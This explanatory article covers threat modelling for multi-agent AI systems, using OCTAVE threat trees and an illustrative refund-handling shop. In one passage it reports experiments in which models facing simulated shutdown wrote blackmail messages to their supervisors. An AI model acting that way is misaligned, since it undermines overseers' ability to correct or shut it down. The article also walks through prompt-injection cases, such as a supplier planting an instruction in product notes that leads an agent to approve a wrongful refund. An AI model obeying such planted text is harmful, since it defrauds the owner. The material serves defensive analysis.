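# Listing threats to multi-agent systems by actor, channel and outcome

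## What does it mean to list the threats to a system of agents?

Threat modelling means working out, from a description of a system, what could go wrong with its security or privacy. Its main product is a list of threats, which are possible events that would harm something the system's owner or users care about, such as a customer's records or the ability to take orders. Analysts made such lists for ordinary software and for whole organisations before anyone made them for artificial intelligence. One long-standing way to write the list is to ask, for each thing worth protecting, who could harm it, through which channel, and with what immediate result. Analysts now ask the same question about systems in which several AI programs work together and pass tasks to one another.

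### Agents and what connects them

An agent is a program that pursues a task with some autonomy and can send messages or take actions. Most agents today run on a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. To act, an agent needs tools, which are other software it can call, such as a web search, a customer database or a payment service. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes such an agent as a process that holds credentials and uses them on a person's behalf to read mailboxes, move money or file tickets. The credentials matter most to a security analyst because they largely determine what the agent can damage.

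A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose outputs can affect one another. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, uses the same criterion. Under its definition, two agents can form a multi-agent system even if they share one language model, but a single agent that plans, criticises and checks its own answer in separate steps does not count as one. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) also requires that each agent be able to make its own decisions, and says that an agent may hold information the others lack. Its definition includes agents with competing goals, such as programs that trade against each other on a market.

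The simplest way agents affect one another is by sending messages, and a system's topology is the pattern of which agents can message which. Agents may also have shared state, meaning memory, files or records that more than one of them can read or write. A note left there by one agent can influence another long after the original exchange has ended. Agents can also affect one another through delegation, in which one party passes a task to another, often with the permissions the task needs.

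"Party" is vague, and the usual technical word is "principal", meaning any person, organisation or program that acts in the system under its own identity or authority. Recent papers define it differently. Yang and colleagues use it only for the participating agents, whereas *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) applies it to independent holders of credentials, who need not match the agents one to one. A threat list needs the broad sense, since customers, employees and suppliers can cause harm without being agents.

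Language models also have a weakness of their own, which is that they receive instructions and the material they are to work on in the same form, as text, and can mistake one for the other. In a prompt injection, someone places text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. In May, CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, released joint guidance on agents with its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, and four other agencies. The guidance gives the example of an agent that monitors email and downloads malware after following an instruction in a phishing message. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) identifies misplaced trust as the root cause. An agent should give most weight to its developer, then to the operator who runs it, then to the user, and least to its environment, which includes documents and tool results.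 According to the survey, most implementations implicitly treat material from the environment as highly trusted.

### One small case, five words

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent that looks up any order number a customer types into the chat. A customer could add one to their own order number and read a stranger's name and address.

The threat is that possible event, and it belongs on the list whether or not any customer has tried it. The vulnerability is the weakness that lets it happen, which here is the missing check on whose order it is. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers weaknesses that a source of threats could exploit or trigger. The word "trigger" matters because an honest customer who mistypes a digit would see the same address.

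The outcome is the immediate result for the asset, the thing worth protecting. In this case, the shop has disclosed an address. The impact is the wider harm that follows, perhaps a complaint, a fine or lost business. InformIT's *Security Risk Analysis with OCTAVE*, a chapter on an older method for assessing an organisation's information security, makes the same distinction. It lists disclosure, modification, interruption and loss as outcomes for the asset, and defines impact as the effect on the organisation. The same outcome can have very different impacts. A leaked address may be a nuisance to one customer and a danger to another who is hiding from a violent relative.

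Most versions of NIST's *risk* entry treat risk as a function of how bad an event's impact would be and how likely the event is. Likelihood is often harder to estimate. The OCTAVE chapter notes that objective data are lacking for some kinds of threat, and it proposes reasoning from scenarios instead of forecasting with probabilities. Systems of agents are newer than the systems that chapter was written for, so their operators have a shorter record of incidents.

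Writers on security do not use "threat" consistently. NIST's *threat* entry collects more than twenty wordings from official documents. Most describe a circumstance or event that could do harm, but one defines a threat as the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event, which is closer to risk. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* adds that some security communities use the word to mean the attacker. Here a threat is the possible event, and the actor is its source. An actor may be a principal, an outsider, or a fault or accident.

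Each entry in the list names an actor, a channel and an outcome. One entry for the shop is "a customer, through the chat, causes the disclosure of another customer's address." Entries leave out likelihood and damage to the business, which makes the first pass easier because an analyst can identify actors, channels and outcomes from the system's design. Assessing impact requires other knowledge. OCTAVE covers it in a later workshop, and the chapter suggests including people from the legal department and strategic planners.

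### Why the list comes before the defences

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, organises the work around four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. The list of threats answers the second question, so it comes before the defences, which answer the third. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) supports such an order with the carpenter's rule "measure twice and cut once".

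If the shop's managers encrypt the chat before listing the threats, they protect customers from eavesdroppers, but the agent still reads out strangers' addresses. A team building a system of agents can make a similar mistake with authentication. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) observe in *MESA* that authentication between agents can establish who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. It cannot establish that the content is true, or that the sender is still under its owner's control. A team that has already listed "a legitimate agent passes on false information" as a threat will see that authentication doesn't prevent it, which a team that started by choosing a product might miss.

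CISA and its partner agencies recommend that organisations model threats while still planning to deploy an agent. The Threat Modeling Manifesto warns against stopping once the threats are listed, which it calls "admiration for the problem", and against focusing too much on adversaries, assets or techniques. It also says that no single representation of a system is ideal and that a second one may expose different problems. That caution applies to a list by actor, channel and outcome too.

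### Why agents are harder to list than a single program

An analyst can often draw one boundary around a single program's code and ask what crosses it. In a multi-agent system, each agent has its own boundary, and the other agents are outside it. If every agent can message every other, the number of one-way channels grows quickly, from twenty with five agents to ninety with ten.

A system of agents also has more principals, and they hold separate roles. In the framework of *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, the agents that discuss a payment, the credential holders who must jointly approve it and the component that executes it may all be different. The executing component cannot observe the true state of the case, so it relies on a claim that may be wrong or out of date. Finding out who could cause a wrong payment therefore means finding out who could influence the discussion, the approval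 or the claim.

Most messages between agents are in natural language, so an analyst can't list every possible input, as they could for a conventional interface that accepts only an order number and an amount. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues regard free-form communication as essential to what these agents can do, but also as what makes new kinds of attack possible. Yang and colleagues note that when an agent summarises or translates what it has read, the new text may no longer show where the information came from or what its author had the authority to ask for. A sequence of exchanges can then be unsafe even though each exchange is valid.

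When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent can end up acting with more permission than the task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example. A user asks a coordinating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. One message contains text that requests a payment. The coordinating agent passes this request to a finance agent without passing on the read-only limit. The finance agent has a valid credential and the payment tool cannot check why it is being called, so the payment goes through.

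Security researchers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which a legitimate component is led to use its own permissions for a party who lacks them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) cites a 1988 paper by Hardy on the problem, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the pattern can defeat many processes that involve no AI. Agents make the chain of delegation longer. *Bounded Agents* (2026) follows authority from user to coordinating agent to sub-agent to tool, and holds that it should narrow at every step. The established web standards for delegated access can record who passed a permission to whom, but they do not calculate and enforce the narrowing. *Intelligent AI Delegation* says that an agent handing on part of a task should hand on only the permissions that part requires. Where a system breaks this rule, the analyst has to follow each permission to every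 place it can reach.

Checking the agents one at a time does not remove the difficulty. Yang and colleagues collect cases in which harmless fragments of a prompt become harmful when combined, and others in which truthful reports lead a group of agents to a false belief. But they caution that a failure in a multi-agent system may have nothing to do with interaction. For many failures, they propose removing the connection between the agents to test whether the effect persists, shrinks or disappears. They add that interaction sometimes makes a system safer.

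### The example system

A customer-service system small enough to list in full will serve as the example throughout. Its five roles come from one of the test scenarios that Li and colleagues used to compare communication channels. The agents decide on refunds, exchanges and warranty claims, and each sees only the records, or has only the authority, that its role requires. In the version used here they divide the work as follows:

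- The customer-facing agent talks to the customer.
- The database agent looks up customers and orders.
- The policy agent finds the rules that apply.
- The transaction agent carries out the decision.
- The supervisor agent collects what the others report and approves or denies the request.

Li and colleagues tried these roles in several topologies, including a hub, in which a central agent exchanges messages with the rest. In the example, the supervisor is at the centre. It can send messages to and receive them from each of the other four agents, which makes eight one-way channels. The other four cannot message one another.

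The rest of the example is illustrative and not from the study. Four principals are outside the group of agents: the customer; a staff operator, who sets up the agents and corrects mistakes; the model provider, a company that runs the language model all five agents use; and a supplier, whose product notes the policy agent reads. The example also adds four channels to the original eight.

| Channel | Who can write to it | Who reads it |
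|---|---|---|
| Eight message channels | Supervisor to each other agent, and each other agent to supervisor | The agent at the receiving end |
| Customer chat | Customer, customer-facing agent | Customer, customer-facing agent |
| Product-notes feed | Supplier | Policy agent |
| Shared case record | All five agents, staff operator | All five agents, staff operator |
| Refund interface | Transaction agent | The shop's payment software |

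The agents can bypass the supervisor through the shared case record, since the policy agent can write a note there that the transaction agent reads directly. The operator and the model provider can also influence the agents outside the twelve channels. The operator writes the agents' standing instructions, and everything an agent reads or produces passes through the provider's model.

One threat on the list for this system might be that the supplier uses the product-notes feed to modify a refund decision. The supplier could do this by adding an instruction to its notes on a kettle to treat every return of that model as within the deadline. The policy agent mistakes the instruction for a rule and reports it to the supervisor. The supervisor then approves a late return, and the transaction agent sends the money, as its permissions allow.

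## How does sorting threats by asset, access, actor, motive and outcome work?

The kettle threat names an actor, a channel and an outcome. The clearest source for this way of writing threats is OCTAVE (Operationally Critical Threat, Asset, and Vulnerability Evaluation), a framework that the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University published in 1999. *Introducing OCTAVE Allegro* (Caralli, Stevens and colleagues, 2007) explains that the institute developed the method to help the US Department of Defense comply with a law on the privacy and security of health records.

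OCTAVE later became a family of three methods. The original suits organisations with 300 or more employees, which work through it in a series of workshops. OCTAVE-S suits organisations of about 100 people or fewer, where a team of three to five knows the business well enough to do without workshops. OCTAVE Allegro, from 2007, focuses on information and takes about half as long to learn. In all three, the team produces a threat profile, which is a structured range of threats to one asset. Threat profiles are still in official use. The US Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Threat Profile Development Guide* (2026) has one table of the data elements in a threat scenario and another of example actor types.

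### From an asset to an outcome

Alberts, Dorofee and colleagues (2005), in *OCTAVE-S Implementation Guide, Version 1.0, Volume 3*, describe each threat by five properties. Asset and outcome mean what they meant for the shop, except that "loss" becomes "loss or destruction". The other three are:

- Access is how an actor reaches the asset, either over the network or physically.
- The actor is who or what may violate the asset's security requirements.
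- The motive is the actor's intent, which is either deliberate or accidental.

"Accidental" is an odd value for a motive. In practice this property records only whether the actor meant to do it.

The team first picks up to five critical assets by considering how badly the organisation would suffer from each of the four outcomes. *OCTAVE-S Implementation Guide, Version 1.0, Volume 10* (Alberts, Dorofee and colleagues, 2005) uses a fictitious hospital called MedSite as its example. MedSite's team chose the main patient database, the paper medical records, the personal computers, a smaller emergency-care system and ABC Systems, the contractor that maintains most of the hospital's computers.

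For each asset, the team then fills in several threat trees. A threat tree is a diagram that begins at the asset and forks once for each remaining property. In the tree for people using network access, access is already fixed, so the tree forks first by actor (inside or outside the organisation), then by motive (accidental or deliberate), and finally into the four outcomes. That makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 end points, or leaves.

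In *OCTAVE-S Implementation Guide, Version 1, Volume 5* (Alberts, Dorofee and colleagues, 2005), a "translation guide" gives an example for every one of the sixteen. In shortened form they are:

| Actor and motive | Disclosure | Modification | Loss or destruction | Interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside, accidental | Wrong file permissions let an employee see a restricted personnel database | An employee types wrong figures into a customer database | An employee deletes a customer file by mistake | An unskilled employee crashes a system |
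| Inside, deliberate | An employee looks up records that policy puts off limits | A data-entry clerk enters false customer details | An employee deletes the designs for a new product | An employee launches an attack that makes a system unavailable |
| Outside, accidental | A temporary worker happens to see personnel data | A temporary worker alters customer data | A temporary worker loses financial data | A temporary worker crashes a system |
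| Outside, deliberate | A corporate spy breaks in and reads customer data | A spy alters financial data | A spy destroys a product design | A spy crashes an airline's scheduling system |

The temporary workers count as outsiders even though they have legitimate access. The fork between inside and outside therefore separates staff from everyone else, rather than people who have a login from people who have to steal one.

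A leaf is only a category, so the team has to turn it into a specific event. If the asset is the online shop's shared case record, "inside, accidental, disclosure" could mean that the staff operator, while correcting a mistake, pastes one customer's address into another customer's case, and the customer-facing agent repeats it in the chat. "Outside, deliberate, modification" could mean that an outsider steals the operator's password and edits the record to show that a kettle was returned when it wasn't.

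OCTAVE-S teams mark a leaf if the threat is even remotely possible, because they can decide to accept it later. They then name specific actors, rate the strength of a deliberate actor's motive, note how often the threat has occurred before, and write down examples. MedSite's team marked every leaf for people using network or physical access to the patient database, so marking the trees ruled out no threats from people. The team narrowed the list later, when it rated the impact on patients and on the hospital.

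### Threats with no attacker

The tree for physical access has the same sixteen leaves. Its examples include a spy who poses as a cleaner to read files, and an employee who accidentally locks the keys inside the office where a file is stored.

Two more trees cover events that need no human action against the asset. The tree for system problems has four sources: software defects, system crashes, hardware defects and malicious code such as viruses. The tree for other problems covers what the organisation cannot control, such as power cuts, telecommunications failures, trouble at a third party and natural disasters. It also has a branch for the layout of buildings and equipment, since anyone walking past a badly placed screen can read it. Blank branches leave room for other problems the team identifies. Neither tree has a fork for access or motive, so each source leads straight to the four outcomes.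 The first tree adds 16 leaves and the second adds 20, bringing the total to 68 when the asset is information.

These events belong on the list because OCTAVE defines a threat by what could happen to the asset. If a server holds the only copy of a record, a fire and a thief can both cause its loss. At MedSite, the team decided that the patient database's availability mattered more than its confidentiality, because patients' health depended on immediate access. Everyone on the team also knew that the database tended to fail at bad moments, which a list of attackers alone would have left out.

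Alberts and colleagues give no example for 11 of the 36 leaves in the two trees, and explain that a blank indicates an unusual or extremely rare possibility. Telecommunications failures, for instance, have an example only for interruption. Disclosure by natural disaster seems absurd, but it does have an example, in which people find confidential memos in the debris after a tornado.

The trees also overlap. If an employee of MedSite's contractor reads patient records, the event fits both "outside, deliberate, disclosure" in the network tree and disclosure through third-party problems. The number of marked leaves is therefore a poor measure of how many distinct threats an organisation faces.

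### What users did with the trees

By 2007 the institute had spent eight years teaching OCTAVE and watching organisations use it. Caralli and colleagues, who worked there, report three problems with the trees. Users often failed to turn a generic path into a real scenario, which made their lists of threats much weaker. They also often failed to notice that one path can hold several scenarios, which may need different remedies. Teams that relied on the trees instead of discussing what could happen risked weakening the whole assessment.

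In the shop, the leaf "outside, deliberate, modification" covers at least three threats that need different defences. The first is the thief with the stolen password. The second is a supplier, who could plant an instruction in its product notes that leads the policy agent to write a false rule into the case record. The third is a customer, who could lie in the chat about having posted a parcel and have the customer-facing agent record the lie as fact. A second login step would stop only the thief, so a team that added one and ticked off the leaf would leave the other two threats in place. To deal with those, the shop must also keep the policy agent from treating product notes as instructions and check the customer's story with the parcel carrier.

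Caralli and colleagues base their criticism on experience in the field and do not say how many threats users missed. Their criticism is still unusually good evidence of its kind, because it comes from the institute that developed the method, which had little reason to exaggerate the faults.

### Questionnaires and containers

In OCTAVE Allegro, users work through three questionnaires instead of the trees. For example, they consider whether an employee could reach a computer system and cause the information on it to be disclosed, then circle "no", "yes (accidentally)" or "yes (intentionally)". They do the same for the other three outcomes and then for outsiders. These questions cover the sixteen combinations of the network tree in plain sentences. A grid of faults and disasters follows.

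Together, the questionnaires offer 82 possible "yes" answers, more than the 68 leaves of OCTAVE-S, so they don't shorten the exercise by leaving out combinations. For each "yes", the user now fills in a worksheet for each real situation that fits, recording the actor, means, motive and outcome. Under means, the user describes in their own words what the actor would do, whereas the tree offered only "network" or "physical".

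Allegro also introduced containers, the places where information is stored, transported or processed. A container may be technical, such as a server or a network; physical, such as a filing cabinet; or a person. Before thinking about threats, the team maps every container that holds the asset, including those that belong to other companies, because information inherits the weaknesses of its containers. If a supplier stores the backup tapes carelessly, the owner's precautions don't help. The problem can get worse when the supplier hires another company the owner has never heard of.

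People count as containers because they store information as knowledge, transport it by talking and process it by thinking and acting. In one of Allegro's examples, only one man knows a product's specifications, and he has never written them down and is talking about leaving. If he leaves, production stops even though no one has attacked anything.

For the shop's refund decisions, a container map would include the shared case record, the connections between the agents, the model provider's computers and the staff operator's memory. The provider's computers are easy to forget because the shop never sees them.

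### Brainstorm first, then use the branches

Caralli and colleagues kept the branches but changed the order of work. In OCTAVE-S, the team marks the trees and then writes down its own concerns. In Allegro, the team first goes through the containers and notes whatever worries come to mind, without trying to be complete. It then uses the questionnaires, which still follow the branches of the trees, to look for threats that nobody mentioned.

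This answers much of the criticism. A team is more likely to think of the man with the unwritten specifications by talking about its colleagues than by reading the word "loss" at the end of a branch. But when people brainstorm, they remember recent trouble and vivid stories. Working through the branches makes them consider duller combinations too, such as employees' mistakes, even if they have been worrying about hackers.

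The reply is weaker for threats that brainstorming missed, because the user must still turn a general question into a real event, which users of the trees found hard. If a user answers "yes" but can't think of a situation, Allegro's instructions are to move on. The team then doesn't fill in a worksheet for the threat or rank it with the other risks.

*Conducting the Risk Analysis (Process 7)*, a chapter on the original method, says that the scenarios in a profile represent the probable range, not necessarily the entire range. But it also suggests that an organisation that defines its threats broadly can be fairly certain that whatever happens will fall within the bounds. That is true mainly because the bounds are so wide. Nearly every theft of data by a stranger falls under "outside, deliberate, disclosure", so that category doesn't help the shop decide which weakness to fix.

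### Where agents do not fit

OCTAVE-S records access and motive only for human actors. It therefore lists a virus as a system problem, alongside a faulty disk, with no branch for how the virus got in, even though somebody wrote and released it. The shop's policy agent would also be listed as a system problem, which would leave out its ability to read the supplier's notes, write to the case record and send messages to the supervisor.

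Treating the agent as an insider still captures its access but makes the motive hard to classify. When the policy agent follows an instruction planted in the notes, the result is not an accident, but the intent was the supplier's. An analyst can fix this part of the scheme fairly easily by letting a program count as an actor with its own access and by recording whose intent, if anyone's, was behind the act.

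The access property needs finer divisions too. All twelve of the shop's channels would count as network access, so the property can't distinguish the customer chat from the refund interface. Containers are more specific, because each is a particular place, but Allegro's three kinds separate technology from people, and an agent is technology that stores, passes on and processes information much as Allegro's human containers do. Agents also routinely alter information, since they summarise and rephrase nearly everything they read. In the questionnaire about people, by contrast, Caralli and colleagues call it unlikely that a key person would pass on information in an altered form that harms the organisation.

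Access that one actor gains through another is harder to add. The supplier has no permission to write to the case record, so an analyst who checks the permissions will find only the five agents and the staff operator, and may leave the supplier off the list. Even if the analyst marks the right leaf, the leaf won't show that the supplier reaches the record through the policy agent.

OCTAVE-S includes a study of routes in a later phase. MedSite's team traced how people reached the patient database and noticed that the emergency-care system and a financial system drew data from it automatically. After the phase, the team saw no reason to change its threat trees, though it added a concern that the contractor's staff could destroy patient data. The team thus recorded programs with access to the asset as part of the infrastructure, not as possible sources of harm.

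Recent methods for AI agents still start from assets but also map the routes an attack could take. In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) first assess the impact of harm to each asset, then draw attack trees to judge how likely that harm is in a given system. The root of an attack tree is an attacker's goal and its branches are the steps that could lead there, whereas the branches of a threat tree are categories. They applied the method to a personal agent running on OpenClaw and calculated how far isolating it from the network and cutting its permissions would limit the damage from a successful prompt injection. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) uses a related diagram that includes defences as well as attacks. The paths in this diagram run through users, a web application, the language model, external tools and the orchestrator, which coordinates the other components.

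In the kettle example, the root of an attack tree would be the wrongly approved refund, and the supplier's route through the policy agent would be one path to it. The analyst still has to choose the root, and can take it from the pairs of assets and outcomes in an OCTAVE-style list.

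## Who are the actors, and which should be treated as possible attackers?

OCTAVE's threat trees divide people into insiders and outsiders. In the shop, this puts the customer and the model provider in the same group, although the customer can only type into a chat and the provider processes everything the agents read. An analyst of a multi-agent system needs a more detailed list of actors, and has to write it before deciding which of them to treat as possible attackers.

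### Finding the principals

An analyst can find most principals by taking each part of the system in turn and asking who uses it, who set it up, who built it, who supplies what it runs on and who writes what it reads. For the shop, the answers fall into seven roles:

| Role | In the shop | Something the role could do |
|---|---|---|
| User | Customer | Lie about having posted a parcel |
| Operator | Staff operator | Give an agent permissions it doesn't need |
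| Developer | Staff operator | Forget to check whose order the database agent looks up |
| Model or tool provider | Model provider | Change the model so that the agents read a rule differently |
| Author of content the agents read | Supplier | Plant an instruction in the product notes |
| Agent | The five agents | Report a rule that doesn't exist |
| Whoever runs shared infrastructure | Staff operator | Delete part of the case record |

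To keep the example small, the staff operator builds the agents, runs them and hosts the case record. A larger firm would divide these roles among several people and companies, and each would need its own row.

Authors control content that an agent reads while working, such as a web page, while providers develop components that the agent's owner installs, such as a tool or a packaged set of instructions. The two are easy to confuse because both supply material from outside, but *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) separates them. Either group could carry out every attack in the paper, so vetting the tools would not protect a shop whose agents still read a hostile supplier's notes.

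*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* has a similar list of positions but adds two that a search for wrongdoers inside the system could miss. One is an employee who grants overly broad credentials, perhaps to save time. The other is a network attacker who has no role in the system but intercepts or replays calls between its components.

### Principals and people

The usual meaning of "principal" in computer security goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which defined it as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and so as the unit of accountability. A principal need not correspond to one person. Someone with access to valuable data might use a second principal without that access for everyday work, to prevent accidents. A committee might share a principal that works only when all its members agree.

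The shop could use the same idea to split its staff operator's access between two logins, one for correcting the case record and one for rewriting the agents' standing instructions. A thief who stole the password for the first login couldn't change the instructions, so the analyst should list the two logins as separate principals.

An analyst who uses a narrower recent definition can leave actors off the list. Yang and colleagues apply the term only to agents, which leaves out the supplier. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* applies it to the human or organisation on whose authority an agent acts, which leaves out the policy agent. Even the 1975 definition omits a stranger whose web page an agent reads, because nobody has authorised the stranger to do anything. The list has to include such outsiders too.

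### Sorting threats by source and target

Security researchers were already classifying threats to software agents in the 1990s. Jansen and Karygiannis (1999), in *Mobile Agent Security*, a guide published by NIST, dealt with programs that could pause on one computer, travel across a network and resume on another, for example to shop around for goods. Their model had only two parts, the agent and the platform that runs it. They sorted threats by source and target:

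- **Agent to platform:** an agent uses so much computing power that the platform can't serve anyone else. A programming error can cause this as well as an attack.
- **Agent to agent:** an agent poses as a well-known seller and persuades another agent to hand over credit card numbers.
- **Platform to agent:** a platform changes an agent's "sell" message to "buy".
- **Others to platform:** someone intercepts an agent's order in transit and replays it several times, so that the agent buys more than its owner intended.

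The last group also includes attacks between platforms and attacks by one agent on another hosted elsewhere, because these work mainly through the network.

A platform could defend itself against a hostile agent with established techniques, such as isolating each agent and controlling what it could reach, but an agent had no equivalent protection from a hostile platform. The platform needed the agent's code and data to run it, so it could watch every instruction, alter the results or stop the program. Jansen and Karygiannis describe the agent as "completely susceptible" to the platform. The agent might detect tampering but couldn't prevent it.

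Detection had limits too. The owner could digitally sign the agent's code, which would reveal any later change to the code but not to information the agent collected as it moved between platforms. For example, a second seller's platform could raise the quote an agent had received from the first seller, and the owner's signature would still be valid. Each platform could sign or encrypt its own results, which exposed some kinds of tampering. But if nobody noticed a change until the agent had made several more stops, it could be impossible to find out who had made it. Oey, Warnier and Brazier, in *Security in Large-Scale Open Distributed Multi-Agent Systems*, consider trusted hardware the most effective remedy, though usually more expensive than software.

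NIST withdrew the guide on 1 August 2018, saying that technology had become significantly more complex than the environment the guide covered, but the problem of the hostile platform remains. The shop's agents don't travel, but all five run on models hosted on the provider's computers, and no instruction to an agent can stop the provider from reading a customer's address or changing an answer. The shop can either run a model on its own machines or trust the provider.

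The kettle threat fits the 1999 scheme less well. The supplier, which is neither an agent nor a platform, writes text that an agent obeys. It doesn't attack the platform, so the threat would need a fifth group, "others to agent".

### Four positions

Yang and colleagues do include the supplier. They searched security, AI and language-processing venues and scholarly indexes, then followed citations in both directions, and found 197 works. Their main synthesis uses the 115 that had passed peer review or had at least ten citations by a fixed date. They use the other 82 more selectively, mainly for emerging problems.

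The review derives four positions from this literature from which an attack can start. An external adversary controls content or services outside the system, as the supplier does. A user-level adversary works through an authorised user interface, as a customer does in the chat. A member adversary controls one or more of the agents. An infrastructure adversary controls something the agents share, such as the coordinator, the message router or the stored records. In the shop, this adversary could be the staff operator, a thief with the operator's password or the model provider. The supervisor agent fits both the member and infrastructure positions, because it is an agent and also the coordinator. The review then traces each attack from its starting position, through the interfaces it crosses, to the resulting risk.

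An attacker's abilities can't be inferred from its position alone. Both the database agent and the transaction agent are members, but only the transaction agent can send money. Researchers also assume very different powers for malicious members. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026), a malicious agent sees only what its neighbours reveal and cannot alter the prompts, memories or outputs of honest agents. In *MAS-Shield* (2025), the attacker can control several workers and some of the auditors who check them, and can coordinate them over time. A defence that works against the first attacker may fail against the second, so the claim that a system "resists malicious members" means little unless its designers specify what those members can do.

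Yang and colleagues therefore ask analysts to state not only the attacker's position but also which messages, records, tools or permissions the attacker controls, how long that control lasts, how many agents are working together, and whose security is at stake. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* adds the attacker's knowledge, which can range from observing inputs and outputs to having full access to the system.

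### Attributes of an attacker among agents

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues propose further attributes for systems of agents, including the attacker's place in the topology and its influence radius, meaning how far the effects of its actions spread. In the shop, the supervisor has the most direct reach because it is at the hub. The policy agent's influence radius is wider than its one message channel suggests, because all five agents read the case record.

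They also consider whether the attacker can write to shared memory, which makes its influence last, and whether it can set the agents' goals, as the staff operator can by rewriting their instructions. Another attribute is how much of the attack the agents carry out without human direction. An agent that can change its approach when a step fails needs less supervision than a fixed script, and may be harder to predict.

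These attributes apply to groups as well as to single attackers. In ordinary network security, analysts usually assume the worst case, in which one powerful adversary controls all compromised machines. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that a similar assumption may suit agents, except that the group can grow during an attack by persuading or compromising others. If the shop's analyst considers each agent only on its own, the list may omit a fraud in which the policy agent writes a false approval into the case record and the transaction agent acts on it.

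### Whom to suspect

The *Systematic Survey* divides actors into six classes: developers, operators, users, other agents, component suppliers, and the environment agents get their information from. It considers a defence unsound if it assumes all six are honest. But a small organisation can't defend equally well against all of them, and published security studies also leave some attackers out. For example, *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) studies malicious agents but excludes attacks on the model's weights, the physical infrastructure and the user.

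A sensible compromise is to list every principal as an actor, then record which ones the shop has decided not to treat as attackers, and why. The shop might trust the model provider because the shop has a contract with it and no practical alternative. Later reviewers can challenge that decision more easily if the provider is on the list. The provider should be listed even if that trust is justified, because an honest company can still have an outage or release a faulty update.

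### Harm that nobody intended

Some harm comes from the design. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) assumes that agents are "benign but fallible" and attributes the underlying risk to permissions beyond what their tasks require. If the shop's database agent only needs to read orders but can also delete them, a misunderstanding can destroy data. Instructions can also cause harm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* identifies a gap between what a person meant by an instruction and how the agent interpreted it. The operator might write "refund damaged goods promptly", meaning after an inspection, and the supervisor might approve refunds based on a complaint alone.

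Other harm comes from the model's mistakes. *MAS-Shield* separates hallucinations and reasoning errors from attacks, and allows for such errors even in uncompromised agents. One agent's mistake can become the next one's input. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents built on the same model can share blind spots. All five of the shop's agents use one model, so if the policy agent misreads a deadline, the supervisor may well misread it the same way. The supervisor's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the policy agent was right.

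An agent that acts against its instructions is harder to classify. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Anthropic in 2025 in which models, including Claude Opus, responded to a simulated threat of shutdown by writing blackmail messages to their supervisors. OCTAVE's two motives fit this case as poorly as they fit the kettle threat, because no outsider had planned the blackmail, but it wasn't a slip like mistyping an order number either.

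For such cases they propose recording whether the intent came from a person with an explicit goal, from behaviour the model learned in training, or from a mixture in which a person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. The damage can look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Tighter access controls can stop a customer who is misusing the chat, but they don't correct a learned habit, which may call for different training or closer monitoring.

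### Malicious, compromised and honest agents

The analyst also needs to know how an agent came to do something harmful. A malicious agent is hostile from the moment it joins. For example, the shop might buy a ready-made policy agent that its maker designed to favour returns of one brand. A compromised agent starts out working properly and later comes under someone else's influence, for instance through a prompt injection. An honest agent can do its own job as intended and still pass on harmful content it has received.

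In the kettle threat, the compromised policy agent follows the planted instruction, and the honest supervisor applies the rule it receives. Yang and colleagues describe a similar attack in which outside content passes through trusted agents to one that can run code or send email. Tracing the content back to its source exposes the violation.

For simplicity, *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) calls both malicious and compromised agents "malicious". That is reasonable for estimating how much damage a hostile agent could do, since both kinds can send the same false messages. It is less useful for choosing a remedy. Checking an agent's maker before installation might keep out a malicious agent, but it wouldn't prevent a later compromise. Resetting a compromised agent may help, as long as the planted text is no longer in the product notes or the case record. Neither measure would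 help with the honest supervisor, which has no fault to remove and needs a way to check where a rule came from.

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* points out that a malicious agent may hide by getting a benign one to carry out the harmful action, so that a simple search for the culprit finds the wrong agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that a harmful agent may be misconfigured or acting on a delegation that someone has manipulated. If the shop's records show only that the transaction agent sent the money, the analyst still has to work out which of these explanations applies.

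### When agents join, leave or create others

The shop has nine principals, and the analyst can name them all in advance. Oey and colleagues note that this is normal in a closed system, where the principals are usually also trusted. In an open system, strangers can bring their own agents. Even a closed system can change during a run if its agents can create others.

Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) argue in *When Child Inherits* that traditional network security works well when principals are fairly stable, such as administrators and long-running services that receive their credentials before they start work. They tested agents that create temporary helpers in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Their working attacks on a standard installation showed that a helper could inherit its parent's entire memory, including malicious instructions, and use resources that its role didn't require. A helper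 could also keep using outdated information after its parent's memory had changed, and one helper could shut down another. They reproduced the weaknesses with models from five other vendors, which suggests that the framework is at fault rather than one company's model.

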